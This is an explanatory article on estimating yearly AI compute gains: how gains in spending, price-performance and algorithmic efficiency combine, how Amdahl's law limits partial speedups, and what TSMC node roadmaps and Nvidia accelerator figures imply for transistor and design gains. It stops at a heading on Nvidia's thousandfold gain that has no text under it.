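# How gains from algorithms, accelerators and transistors combine in AI progress

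## What is being estimated, and how yearly gains compound

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on very large amounts of arithmetic, and the amount of useful arithmetic they can do per dollar and per joule of energy grows every year. This is because manufacturers shrink transistors, chip designers arrange the transistors to suit neural networks, and researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. Forecasters often estimate a yearly gain for each and multiply the three, but the result can be badly wrong if they choose the wrong figures to multiply.

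A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing, such as N3 or N2 at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The numbers once referred to a length on the chip but no longer do. A designer who moves from N3 to N2 gets a higher transistor density (more transistors per unit of chip area) and can use the extra transistors to add arithmetic units.

Chip design can add a gain even when the manufacturing node stays the same. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of four rows and four columns takes 64 multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running total. A simple processor needs a separate instruction for each step. A matrix instruction triggers all 64 at once, so the chip uses less energy and circuitry to handle instructions.

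A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to give each token information from other tokens in the context, the text the model is processing. If every token in a 100,000-token context attends to all the earlier ones, the model has to process about 5 billion pairs. If each token attends to only 2,000 earlier ones, there are about 200 million pairs, or 25 times fewer. Limiting attention in this way is called sparse attention, or learned sparse attention when a trained component selects the tokens.

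### Operations, chips and models

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The computation in a training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s.

An accelerator is a chip for the matrix arithmetic used in neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. Its speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number and how those bits are divided. The same accelerator usually performs many more operations per second in FP8 (8 bits) than in FP32 (32 bits), so a speed is hard to interpret unless the format is given.

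Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, and inference is the use of the finished model. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because it adds a second pass through the network to work out how to adjust the parameters, and this pass takes about twice as much computation as the first. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This rule of thumb ignores the computation that attention does on pairs of tokens, which adds little in short contexts but can make up most of the total in very long ones.

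### Effective compute as a product

Effective compute puts hardware and algorithms into one number. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes it for the largest training run as a product of three quantities, which in the terms used here are:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is measured in dollars, and price-performance is the computing performance that a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, expressed as a ratio to its level at a reference date. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The same split works for energy, with joules in place of dollars.

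The middle term needs a conversion, because people usually quote price-performance as FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price, while the compute for a training run is measured in total FLOP. Nvidia's H100 accelerator performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts its 2025 price at $26,000. That is about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If the chip works for four years at 40% of its peak speed, each dollar buys about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting the cost of electricity or the rest of the server. The four years and the 40% are assumptions, but they don't affect a yearly growth factor if they stay constant.

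In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly factors of 2.5 for spending, 1.5 for price-performance and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds too. If the factor for algorithms were 6, a figure they also cite, the total gain would be twice as large after one year and eight times as large after three.

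The formula also assumes, as in Davidson's framework, that better software only reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. A post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter represents this as a line of capability against training compute, which each innovation shifts sideways by a fixed factor. But some innovations make the line steeper, so their gain is scale-dependent, meaning it grows with the amount of computation used. Part of the apparent algorithmic progress then comes from the spending that made the runs larger. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the assumption, because it can greatly reduce the computation needed to reproduce an existing capability without giving a developer who trains at the frontier any new capability for the same computation.

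### Where transistors and chip design sit

Smaller transistors and better chip design have no terms of their own in the product. Both sit inside price-performance:

gain in price-performance = (transistor gain × design gain) ÷ increase in chip price

Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips shows why price matters. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Using 200 instead of 37 when multiplying the gains together would overstate the result more than fivefold.

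Separating the two terms on top is harder. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University, writing for SIGARCH, the ACM's computer-architecture group, estimate how much faster a chip ought to be from its physical characteristics alone, such as its node, size and power budget. They then divide the actual gain by that estimate. The result is the design gain, which they call the chip specialization return. Suppose a new accelerator has twice the FLOP/s of its rival but four times as many transistors, equally fast. Its design gain is 0.5, meaning its designers got half as much out of each transistor as their competitors did.

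Their method also gives a reason to doubt that design gains continue at a steady yearly rate. In graphics, video decoding and Bitcoin mining, they found that most of the recent improvement came from better transistors and little from design. Deep learning was still gaining from both. But there are only so many good ways to map a computation onto a chip, and a designer can gain from each only once.

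A chip's price can reflect profit margins as well as technology. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.88 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Part of that gap exists because the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin.

### Doubling times and three-year totals

A yearly factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied each year, so 1.5 means growth of 50% a year. After t years a quantity with yearly factor g has grown by g to the power t. The time it takes to double is

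doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For g = 1.5 that is 0.693 ÷ 0.405, or 1.7 years.

| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Gain over three years | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 years | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 1.6 | 1.5 years | 4.1 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 15.6 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 27 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 125 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1,000 | 1.00 |

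An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the last column is the base-10 logarithm of the first. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lets readers switch between all three ways of stating a rate. This helps when comparing forecasts, since one forecaster may write "5× per year" and another "doubling every five months" for nearly the same rate.

The yearly factor for a gain over n years is the nth root of the total. The 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 took about nine years, and the ninth root of 37 is 1.49. Averaging yearly percentages gives the wrong answer. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of chips bought rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. The two-year gain is 1.23 × 1.91 = 2.35, or a factor of 1.53 a year. The average of the two percentages is 57%, which would imply a two-year gain of 2.46.

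Small errors in the yearly factor also compound. Epoch AI fits a trend of 49% growth a year to its quarterly figures from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Over three years, 49% a year compounds to a factor of 3.3, and the ends of the interval give factors of 2.5 and 4.6.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so Davidson can write the growth rate of effective compute as the sum of the growth rates of software, price-performance and spending. This works for logarithmic growth rates but not for percentages. In the numbers from Genewein and colleagues, yearly growth is 200% for algorithms, 150% for spending and 50% for price-performance. Adding these gives 400%, a factor of 5, but the correct factor is 3 × 2.5 × 1.5, or 11.25. The base-10 logarithms of those three factors are 0.477, 0.398 and 0.176. They add up to 1.051, and 10 to the power 1.051 is about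 11.25. Logarithms also give a fair way to divide the credit. On these numbers, algorithms account for 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and price-performance for 17%.

### Amdahl's law

All of this assumes that each gain applies to the whole computation, but many apply only to part of it. For example, a matrix instruction speeds up only matrix multiplication, and sparse attention saves work only in attention.

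The rule for such partial gains goes back to Amdahl (1967), a computer architect at IBM who was arguing against machines with many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in practice were housekeeping, he observed, and these had to run one after another. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. So however many processors an engineer added, the machine would top out at five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. His paper contains no equations. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern form. If an improvement speeds up a fraction f of a computation by a factor S, then

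overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ S)

Speeding up half the work tenfold gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even an infinite gain on that half would give only 2, because the other half still takes as long as before. If f is the fraction of the work that is sped up, the ceiling is 1 ÷ (1 − f). In Hill and Marty's example, 99% of a program runs in parallel, so the ceiling is 100. The speedup is 72 with 256 processors and 91 with 1,024.

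If attention makes up 30% of a model's total work, the 25-fold saving in the sparse attention example gives an overall gain of 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 25), or about 1.4. The 25-fold figure is correct for attention alone, but a product of gains for the whole model should use 1.4. Attention's share isn't constant, since it rises with the length of the context.

Repeated speedups of the same part also add less and less to the overall speedup. After a tenfold speedup of half the work, that half takes up only 9% of the new running time. A second tenfold speedup of the same half raises the overall speedup from 1.8 to only 1.98. Squaring the first overall speedup would give 3.3, which is above the maximum possible speedup of 2.

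### What has to accompany a yearly figure

Anyone who quotes a yearly gain should name the quantity, the baseline, the period, and whether the figure concerns training or inference.

The choice of quantity matters because two measures of "performance per dollar" can count different things. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts FP32 operations per second. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A new matrix instruction for 16-bit numbers raises Epoch AI's measure but can leave the FP32 measure unchanged. Doubling a chip's speed by halving the number of bits raises neither measure, although a developer whose model tolerates the shorter format gets twice the operations for the same money.

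For a chip, the baseline includes the reference chip and whether dollars are adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's figure is 49% in constant 2025 dollars and 45% without the adjustment. For an algorithm, the baseline is the older method that the new one replaces, and a weak older method makes any replacement look good.

The choice of period can mislead more than either. In Epoch AI's series, price-performance grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 49% figure is a fair average for the whole period but describes neither stretch well.

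Training and inference need separate products, because an algorithm can save a lot of computation in one and little in the other. An estimate may also omit the spending term. To estimate the cost of running a fixed workload, Genewein and colleagues multiply only the hardware gain of 1.5 and an inference gain of 3, and round the result down to a fourfold gain a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The prices developers charge for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster than that since 2023, but they also reflect competition between sellers, so a fall in price can't be used to measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

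## Estimating the gain from smaller transistors

A new process node increases transistor density and lets a chip designer run a circuit faster on the same power, or at the same speed on less power. Manufacturers quote separate figures for density, speed and power, but the speed and power gains are alternatives. If TSMC promises 15% more speed or 30% less power, a designer who takes all of the speed gets none of the power saving. Multiplying the three figures together therefore counts part of the gain twice.

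### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, which is a yearly factor of 1.41. People now use "Moore's law" for growth in the number of transistors per chip, per unit of area or per dollar. These three measures used to rise at similar rates but no longer do, so anyone who relies on Moore's law for an estimate has to specify which one they are using.

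For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses in switching is

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose an engineer shrinks every dimension of the transistor, and its voltage, by a factor k. Then C falls by k, V² falls by k², and the transistor can switch k times as fast, so its power falls by k². But k² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the power per unit area stays the same. With k = 1.4, the chip has twice as many transistors running 40% faster and gives off no more heat.

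This ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage couldn't keep falling. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off, and below about one volt the leakage began to cancel the power saved. If the voltage stays fixed while the transistor shrinks and speeds up as before, each transistor uses as much power as the old one, and a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers mostly stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for more units working in parallel. That suits neural networks, since a chip can split a matrix multiplication among thousands of units.

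### TSMC's steps from N5 to A12

N5 entered volume production in 2020. Most of the figures below for later nodes come from TSMC itself, including its announcements of A14 (TSMC, 2025) and of A13 and A12 (TSMC, 2026). AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* gives the smaller steps and the dates for the N3 family. The speed and power figures for A14 against N2P come from Shilov's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). TSMC had planned A16 for 2026, but TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) puts volume production in 2027.

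| Step | Volume production of the newer node | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | late 2023 | +18% | −34% | logic 1.6×, chip 1.3× |
| N3E to N3P | second half of 2024 | +5% | −5 to −10% | chip 1.04× |
| N3E to N2 | late 2025 | +15% | −30% | chip over 1.15× |
| N3E to N2P | second half of 2026 | +18% | −36% | logic 1.2×, chip 1.15× |
| N2P to A16 | 2027 | +8 to 10% | −15 to −20% | chip 1.07 to 1.10× |
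| N2P to N2U | 2028 | +3 to 4% | −8 to −10% | logic 1.02 to 1.03× |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | up to +15% | up to −30% | logic over 1.2× |
| N2P to A14 | 2028 | +14% | −23% | 1.22 to 1.25× |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | no figure | no figure | 1.06× (6% less area) |
| A14 to A12 | 2029 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

A16 and A12 put the power wires on the back of the chip, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires. This raises density a little without shrinking the transistors.

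"Logic" density counts only the circuits that compute. "Chip" density describes a mixed chip, which TSMC assumes is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory (SRAM, static random-access memory) and 20% analog circuits, such as those that send signals off the chip. Chip density rises much less than logic density because memory and analog circuits shrink much less than logic. From N5 to N3E, logic became 1.6 times as dense and memory about 1.06 times. The gain for the whole chip follows Amdahl's law, with area in place of running time. If the analog part hadn't shrunk at all, the same chip would take up 0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.3 ÷ 1.06 + 0.2 = 0.80 of its old area, a density gain of 1.26 times. TSMC's figure of 1.3 implies that the analog part shrank slightly too.

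The power figures in the two rows for A14 differ mostly because the baselines differ. N2P uses 5 to 10% less power than N2, so a 30% saving against N2 is a saving of 22 to 26% against N2P. The speed figure, however, has improved. N2P is 5% faster than N2, so 15% over N2 would be about 10% over N2P, and TSMC now promises 14%. Shilov links the improvement to "Boost Cells", fast building blocks that a designer can place where a circuit would otherwise be too slow.

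Published density gains for A14 also vary. In 2025, TSMC announced a gain of more than 20% over N2. Shilov reports 22% for transistors as drawn in the layout and 23% for logic, both against N2P, while Schilling, in *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, reports 25%. Since N2P follows the same design rules as N2, the choice of baseline should matter little.

### Yearly factors

A gain of 25% over about three years is a yearly factor of 1.08, and a gain of 20% would be 1.06. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 2.8 over three years, so A14's density increase is well under a fifth of what Moore's law would require.

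TSMC's earlier steps between process nodes brought much larger gains in logic density. TSMC reports a threefold gain from N16 to N7, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* reports a 1.8-fold gain from N7 to N5.

| Step | Period | Gain in logic density | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015 to 2018 | 3 | 1.44 |
| N7 to N5 | 2018 to 2020 | 1.8 | 1.34 |
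| N5 to N3E | mid-2020 to late 2023 | 1.6 | 1.14 |
| N3E to N2 | late 2023 to late 2025 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| N2 to A14 | late 2025 to 2028 | 1.2 to 1.25 | 1.06 to 1.08 |

The dates are approximate, and shifting them by half a year would noticeably change some of the factors but wouldn't reverse the decline. The figures also cover only logic. Chip density rose by a factor of about 1.08 a year from N5 to N3E and about 1.07 a year from N3E to N2.

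TSMC's rivals don't promise anything much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* lists Intel's 14A node as 1.3 times as dense as its 18A, with production tentatively in 2028. Intel began making 18A in 2025, so density would grow by a factor of about 1.09 a year. Intel also plans to adopt High-NA EUV, a newer type of lithography that prints finer patterns. TSMC has no plans to use it through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

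Energy efficiency has improved faster than density. By TSMC's figures, the same logic running at the same speed needs 0.66 × 0.64 × 0.77 = 0.33 times as much power on A14 as on N5. That is about 3.1 times as many operations per joule in eight years, or 1.15 times a year, and is close to the total factor of 2.5 to 3 that Nvidia attributes to process technology. The power saving also roughly offsets the higher density. N2P needs 0.64 times the power of N3E for the same logic and fits 1.2 times as much logic into the same area, so heat per unit area falls by about 23%. From N2P to A14 it falls by about 5%. Designers can therefore still fill the space that a shrink frees up, provided the circuits don't also run much faster.

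For a data center that is short of power, 1.15 is the more useful of these factors. But it is probably an upper estimate for the whole accelerator, because it applies to logic circuits under conditions that TSMC chooses, and an accelerator also uses much of its power to move data to and from memory and other chips.

### On-chip memory

SRAM usually uses six transistors to store one bit. It holds the numbers that the arithmetic units are about to use, because fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes much more time and energy than multiplying it.

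SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* gives the area of one memory cell as 0.021 square micrometres on N5 and 0.0199 on N3, a reduction of only 5%, while logic became 1.6 times as dense. Schilling reports that memory density rose 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2. These gains total 18% in five and a half years, or 3% a year, while logic density rose by about 13% a year.

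For A14, TSMC claims a further 28% gain in memory density, more than the two previous steps combined. In TSMC's *Logic*, the company's summary of its transistor research, N2 reaches about 38 megabits per square millimetre. A 28% gain would bring that to about 48. If TSMC delivers this, memory would for once shrink slightly more than logic, but no A14 products will be available to test the claim before 2028.

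Because memory shrinks slowly, it takes up a growing share of an unchanged design. Memory occupies 30% of the area of TSMC's mixed chip on N5. If the chip moved to N2 and its analog part stayed the same size, memory would take up 36% of the chip, about as much as all the logic. A designer can accept that, or give the chip less memory for each arithmetic unit and fetch more data from outside the chip.

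A language model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits each needs 800,000 megabits of memory. On N2, that much SRAM would fill about 21,000 square millimetres, or 25 of the largest chips that TSMC can make, with no room for arithmetic. On A14, it would still fill 20 chips. Accelerators therefore keep the parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor.

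Nvidia describes token generation as limited by memory, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. Its Rubin accelerator has 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 2.8 times as much as its predecessor, Blackwell. Nvidia attributes this increase to the wider connection of the new HBM4 standard, a new memory controller and closer integration of memory and computation. Since this improvement, made in about two years, came mostly from sources other than smaller transistors, a logic-density gain is the wrong figure for estimating the gain in token generation.

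### Transistors per package

Transistor counts for new accelerators have risen much faster than density, because manufacturers can also use more silicon. The size of a single die (one continuous piece of silicon) is limited by the lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern through a mask called a reticle and can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at a time. Nvidia had come close to this limit by 2017. To get much more silicon into one accelerator, it had to put several dies in a package.

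The figures for the first four generations below come from *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), and the transistor count for Rubin comes from Nvidia. The years are when Nvidia introduced each chip, and the densities are calculated from the other columns.

| Accelerator | Year | Process | Transistors | Silicon area | Millions per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 2017 | 12 nm | 21 billion | 815 mm² | 26 |
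| Ampere | 2020 | N7 | 54 billion | 826 mm² | 65 |
| Hopper | 2022 | 4N | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4NP | 208 billion | over 1,600 mm² | up to 130 |
| Rubin | 2026 | N3P | 336 billion | two dies near the limit | about 200 |

Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper. Most of that increase comes from the second die, which doubled the area. The remaining factor of 1.3 came without a full new node, because Hopper's 4N process and Blackwell's 4NP process both belong to TSMC's 5-nanometre family.

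From Blackwell to Rubin, the transistor count rose by a factor of 1.6 in about two years, or 1.27 per year, and this time density accounts for nearly all of the increase. Both chips consist of two dies close to the size limit. Nvidia hasn't given Rubin's exact area, but even if both of its dies were at that limit, density would still have risen by a factor of 1.5. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* identifies the process as N3P. TSMC's figures give N3P about 1.35 times the density of N5 for a mixed chip, so Nvidia's gain was larger than TSMC's figure would suggest. A likely reason is that an accelerator contains more logic than TSMC's mixed chip.

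Over the four years from Hopper to Rubin, the number of transistors per package grew 4.2-fold, or 1.43-fold a year, which is in line with Moore's law. Transistor density grew only about 1.2-fold a year, and the rest of the increase came from doubling the amount of silicon in each package.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which mounts processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a common base, now extends to an area of 5.5 reticles. The company has announced 9.5 reticles for 2027, 14 for 2028, and a 40-reticle, wafer-scale system for 2029. The 14-reticle package would hold about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. Even with no improvement in density, ten compute dies would have five times as many transistors as the two in a two-die package.

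But those ten dies also use about five times the silicon and five times the power. The higher cost of the package cancels most of the gain in price-performance. The remaining gain comes from communication that is faster and uses less energy. Tirumala and Wong explain that Nvidia makes its dies as large as possible because data moves with the least delay and energy inside one piece of silicon. Blackwell's two dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, which lets software treat them as one processor. A larger package can therefore keep its arithmetic units busier, which an estimator should count as a gain in the share of peak speed a model can use.

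Stacking dies has similar limits. TSMC plans to offer A14 dies stacked on A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times the connection density of its N2 stacks. Stacking two dies doubles the transistors per square millimetre of package and shortens the distance data has to travel. However, each layer costs about as much to make as a separate die, and the heat from both layers has to leave through the same surface.

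### Cost per transistor

A denser node makes transistors cheaper only if density rises faster than the price of a finished wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut the dies:

change in cost per transistor = change in wafer price ÷ gain in density

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, but the density figures show how much they could rise before transistors stop getting cheaper. From N5 to N2, chip density rises by a factor of 1.3 × 1.15, or about 1.5. If an N2 wafer costs more than 1.5 times as much as an N5 wafer, a transistor in a mixed chip costs more on N2. The break-even ratio is about 1.9 for pure logic but only 1.18 for memory, which gives designers a reason to leave some of the memory on an older node, in a separate die. These ratios assume the same share of working dies on both nodes, but new nodes usually start out with more defects.

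The prices of finished accelerators offer a rough check. The P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors, and the GB300, a Blackwell chip, has 208 billion. That is 13.6 times as many transistors for about 5.5 times the price in Epoch AI's comparison. A dollar therefore buys about 2.5 times as many transistors as it did nine years earlier, a yearly factor of 1.11.

That figure probably understates how far manufacturing costs fell, because Nvidia's profit margins have grown since 2016 and the GB300's price covers far more memory. But the period includes TSMC's two large steps, from N16 to N7 and from N7 to N5, and the next few years have no comparable step. Without wafer prices, a reasonable guess is that transistors per dollar will grow by a factor of 1.1 a year, though growth could easily be lower if TSMC raises prices as fast as density.

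### How much room is left

In 2021 there was a good case that transistor density could still increase a lot. The density of the most advanced chips had doubled about every two and a half years for half a century, despite many predictions that this was about to stop. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a forecast by engineers from across the industry, still projected that transistors would shrink until about 2028. Its projections implied around a billion transistors per square millimetre by then, about 20 times the density of GPUs in 2021. After that, designers could stack transistors vertically, as makers of flash memory were already doing with more than 100 layers.

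Progress since then has been slower. The roadmap once projected wiring with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance from one wire to the next) for 2028, and now projects it for 2033. This is partly because engineers found other ways to save space, such as moving the power wires to the back of the chip, so the delay doesn't mean an equivalent loss of density. But Rubin has about 200 million transistors per square millimetre. Reaching a billion would take a fivefold increase, and A14 offers about a 1.2-fold increase. Circuits may still be far from their physical limits, but chipmakers are approaching those limits much more slowly than they used to.

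Some forecasters estimate that transistor density grows by a factor of 1.25 a year, which roughly matches the past. From Volta to Rubin, density rose nearly eightfold in nine years, a factor of 1.25 or 1.26 a year. But Volta used a 12-nanometre process related to N16, so those nine years include the same two large steps that make the gain look bigger in the price comparison.

The gain from smaller transistors looks likely to be lower over the next few years than the historical 1.25 a year. By TSMC's figures, a successor to Rubin that moved from N3P to A16 would gain about 20% in chip density and perhaps 25% in logic density, which is 1.06 to 1.08 a year over three years. Nvidia got more from its last move than TSMC's mixed-chip figure suggested and may do so again, so 1.1 a year is a fair central estimate for an accelerator and 1.2 an optimistic one. At 1.1 a year, the gain over three years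 is 1.33, compared with 1.95 at the historical rate.

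## Estimating the gain from new instructions and number formats

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes most of the speedup in the company's chips since 2012 to instructions that each do far more arithmetic and numbers that take up fewer bits. An estimator can multiply the gain from these design changes by the gain in transistors only if both are measured on the same basis, which means measuring the design gain per transistor. Most published figures measure it for a whole chip.

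### The cost of an instruction

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), whatever the instruction computes. His figures are for an old 45-nanometre process, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute values.

| Instruction | What it computes | Energy for the arithmetic | Overhead as Dally gives it | Overhead as a share of all energy |
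|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | one 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 2000% | 95% |
| HDP4A | four multiplications, added up | 6 pJ | 500% | 83% |
| HMMA | a 16-bit matrix product | 110 pJ | 22% | 21% |
| IMMA | an 8-bit integer matrix product | 160 pJ | 16% | 16% |

The last column puts the four instructions on the same basis. Dally's first two percentages compare the overhead with the arithmetic, while the other two are close to the overhead's share of the total.

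With HFMA, a multiplication and addition uses 31.5 picojoules, of which 1.5 go to the arithmetic and 30 to overhead. HDP4A reduces the total to 9 picojoules. HMMA uses 110 picojoules before overhead, which would cover roughly 64 multiplications and additions, the number needed to multiply two four-by-four matrices. Including overhead, each then takes about 2.2 picojoules, roughly one-fourteenth as much as with HFMA.

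Little of this gain is left. Even removing all the remaining overhead would only reduce the energy of an HMMA from 140 to 110 picojoules and that of an IMMA from 190 to 160, a one-time gain of 1.2 to 1.3 times.

Designers still make matrix instructions larger, but most of the benefit now comes from the transistors that do the extra multiplications. Tensor cores are the units that execute matrix instructions, and those in Nvidia's Rubin can multiply and add up twice as many pairs of numbers per clock cycle as those in Blackwell. A product that took four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. Halving the passes saves some loop overhead, but the chip needs transistors to do twice as many multiplications per cycle, and the doubled speed depends on them.

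### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

A circuit that multiplies two b-bit whole numbers forms b² one-bit products and adds them. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the multiplier to about a quarter of its size. Floating-point formats store a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The same scaling applies to the fraction, because the chip multiplies only the fractions and adds the exponents. The fraction has 24 bits in FP32 and 11 in FP16, including a leading 1 that the format doesn't store. The squares of 24 and 11 differ by a factor of 4.8, and Dally's measured areas differ by a factor of 4.7.

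| Operation (45 nm) | Energy | Circuit area |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, 32-bit floating point | 3.7 pJ | 7,700 µm² |
| Multiply, 16-bit floating point | 1.1 pJ | 1,640 µm² |
| Multiply, 8-bit integer | 0.2 pJ | 282 µm² |
| Add, 32-bit floating point | 0.9 pJ | 4,184 µm² |
| Add, 16-bit floating point | 0.4 pJ | 1,360 µm² |
| Add, 8-bit integer | 0.03 pJ | 36 µm² |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 pJ | |
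| Read 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 pJ | |

A designer can fit 27 multipliers for 8-bit integers in the area of one FP32 multiplier. Memory traffic falls only in proportion to the number of bits, but reading 32 bits from a separate memory chip takes 3,200 times as much energy as an 8-bit multiplication. That read can deliver one FP32 number or eight 4-bit numbers. When a model generates tokens and the chip mostly waits for memory, nearly all the benefit of smaller formats comes from the reduced memory traffic.

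The saving on arithmetic also shrinks as formats get shorter, because a chip has to keep the running total in a longer format than the numbers it multiplies. *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* (Dally, 2021) estimates the energy used by a complete 8-bit multiply-and-add circuit, measured in multiples of the energy used by one bit of a simple adder. The multiplier uses 102 units, the 24-bit adder 48 and the register that holds the total another 48, for a total of 198. A 4-bit multiplier would use a quarter of the 102 units. If the running total stayed at 24 bits, the whole circuit would use 122 units, reducing energy by a factor of only 1.6. Even if multiplication used no energy, the factor would be 2.1.

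### How four bits can be enough

A 4-bit format can represent at most 16 values. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the largest is only 12 times the smallest. The numbers inside a language model span a much wider range.

Block scaling solves this by giving each small block of numbers its own scale factor. If the largest number in a matrix is 60 and the whole matrix shares a scale factor of 10, the smallest positive value the format can represent is 5, and anything below 2.5 becomes zero. With block scaling, a block of 16 numbers no larger than 0.6 can use a scale factor of 0.1 and represent values down to 0.05. A very large number then reduces the precision of only the 15 others in its block. The chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers, adds up the products in each block and applies the scale factors once to the sum.

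NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes an average of 4.5 bits instead of 4. A model's parameters therefore need 1.8 times less memory than in plain FP8, instead of 2 times less.

Dally's group tested an earlier version of the idea, with one scale factor for every 16 to 64 numbers, on a chip made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The scaling circuits added 0.8% to the chip's energy use, and Dally reports a negligible loss of accuracy on BERT, an older language model. The chip performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule, against about 9 trillion for an H100 using 8-bit numbers. But because it measured only 0.153 square millimetres, ran at a very low voltage and worked on inputs that were half zeros, the tenfold difference is a poor guide to what a data-center chip could reach.

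### Skipping zeros in hardware

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, added support for 2:4 structured sparsity. In every group of four parameters, at least two must be zero, and the chip skips them. This doubles the peak speed, but only for a model that still works after its developer has set half its parameters to zero in this pattern. For training, Nvidia quotes Rubin's speed without sparsity.

Rubin also applies the pattern to activations, the intermediate results that a model computes for each input. In attention, the chip first computes a score for each pair of tokens, then uses only two of every four scores in the remaining steps. Nvidia claims that this makes those steps about twice as fast, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If scoring takes half of attention's original time and gets no faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup for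 attention of 1.33 times (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25)).

Nvidia says that most models need no retraining and that an operator can turn the feature on with a software flag. It has shown benchmark results in which sparse models are about as accurate as dense ones. These are the company's own tests, and the criterion for accuracy varied between benchmarks, so the doubling from sparsity deserves less weight than a doubling of dense speed.

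### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

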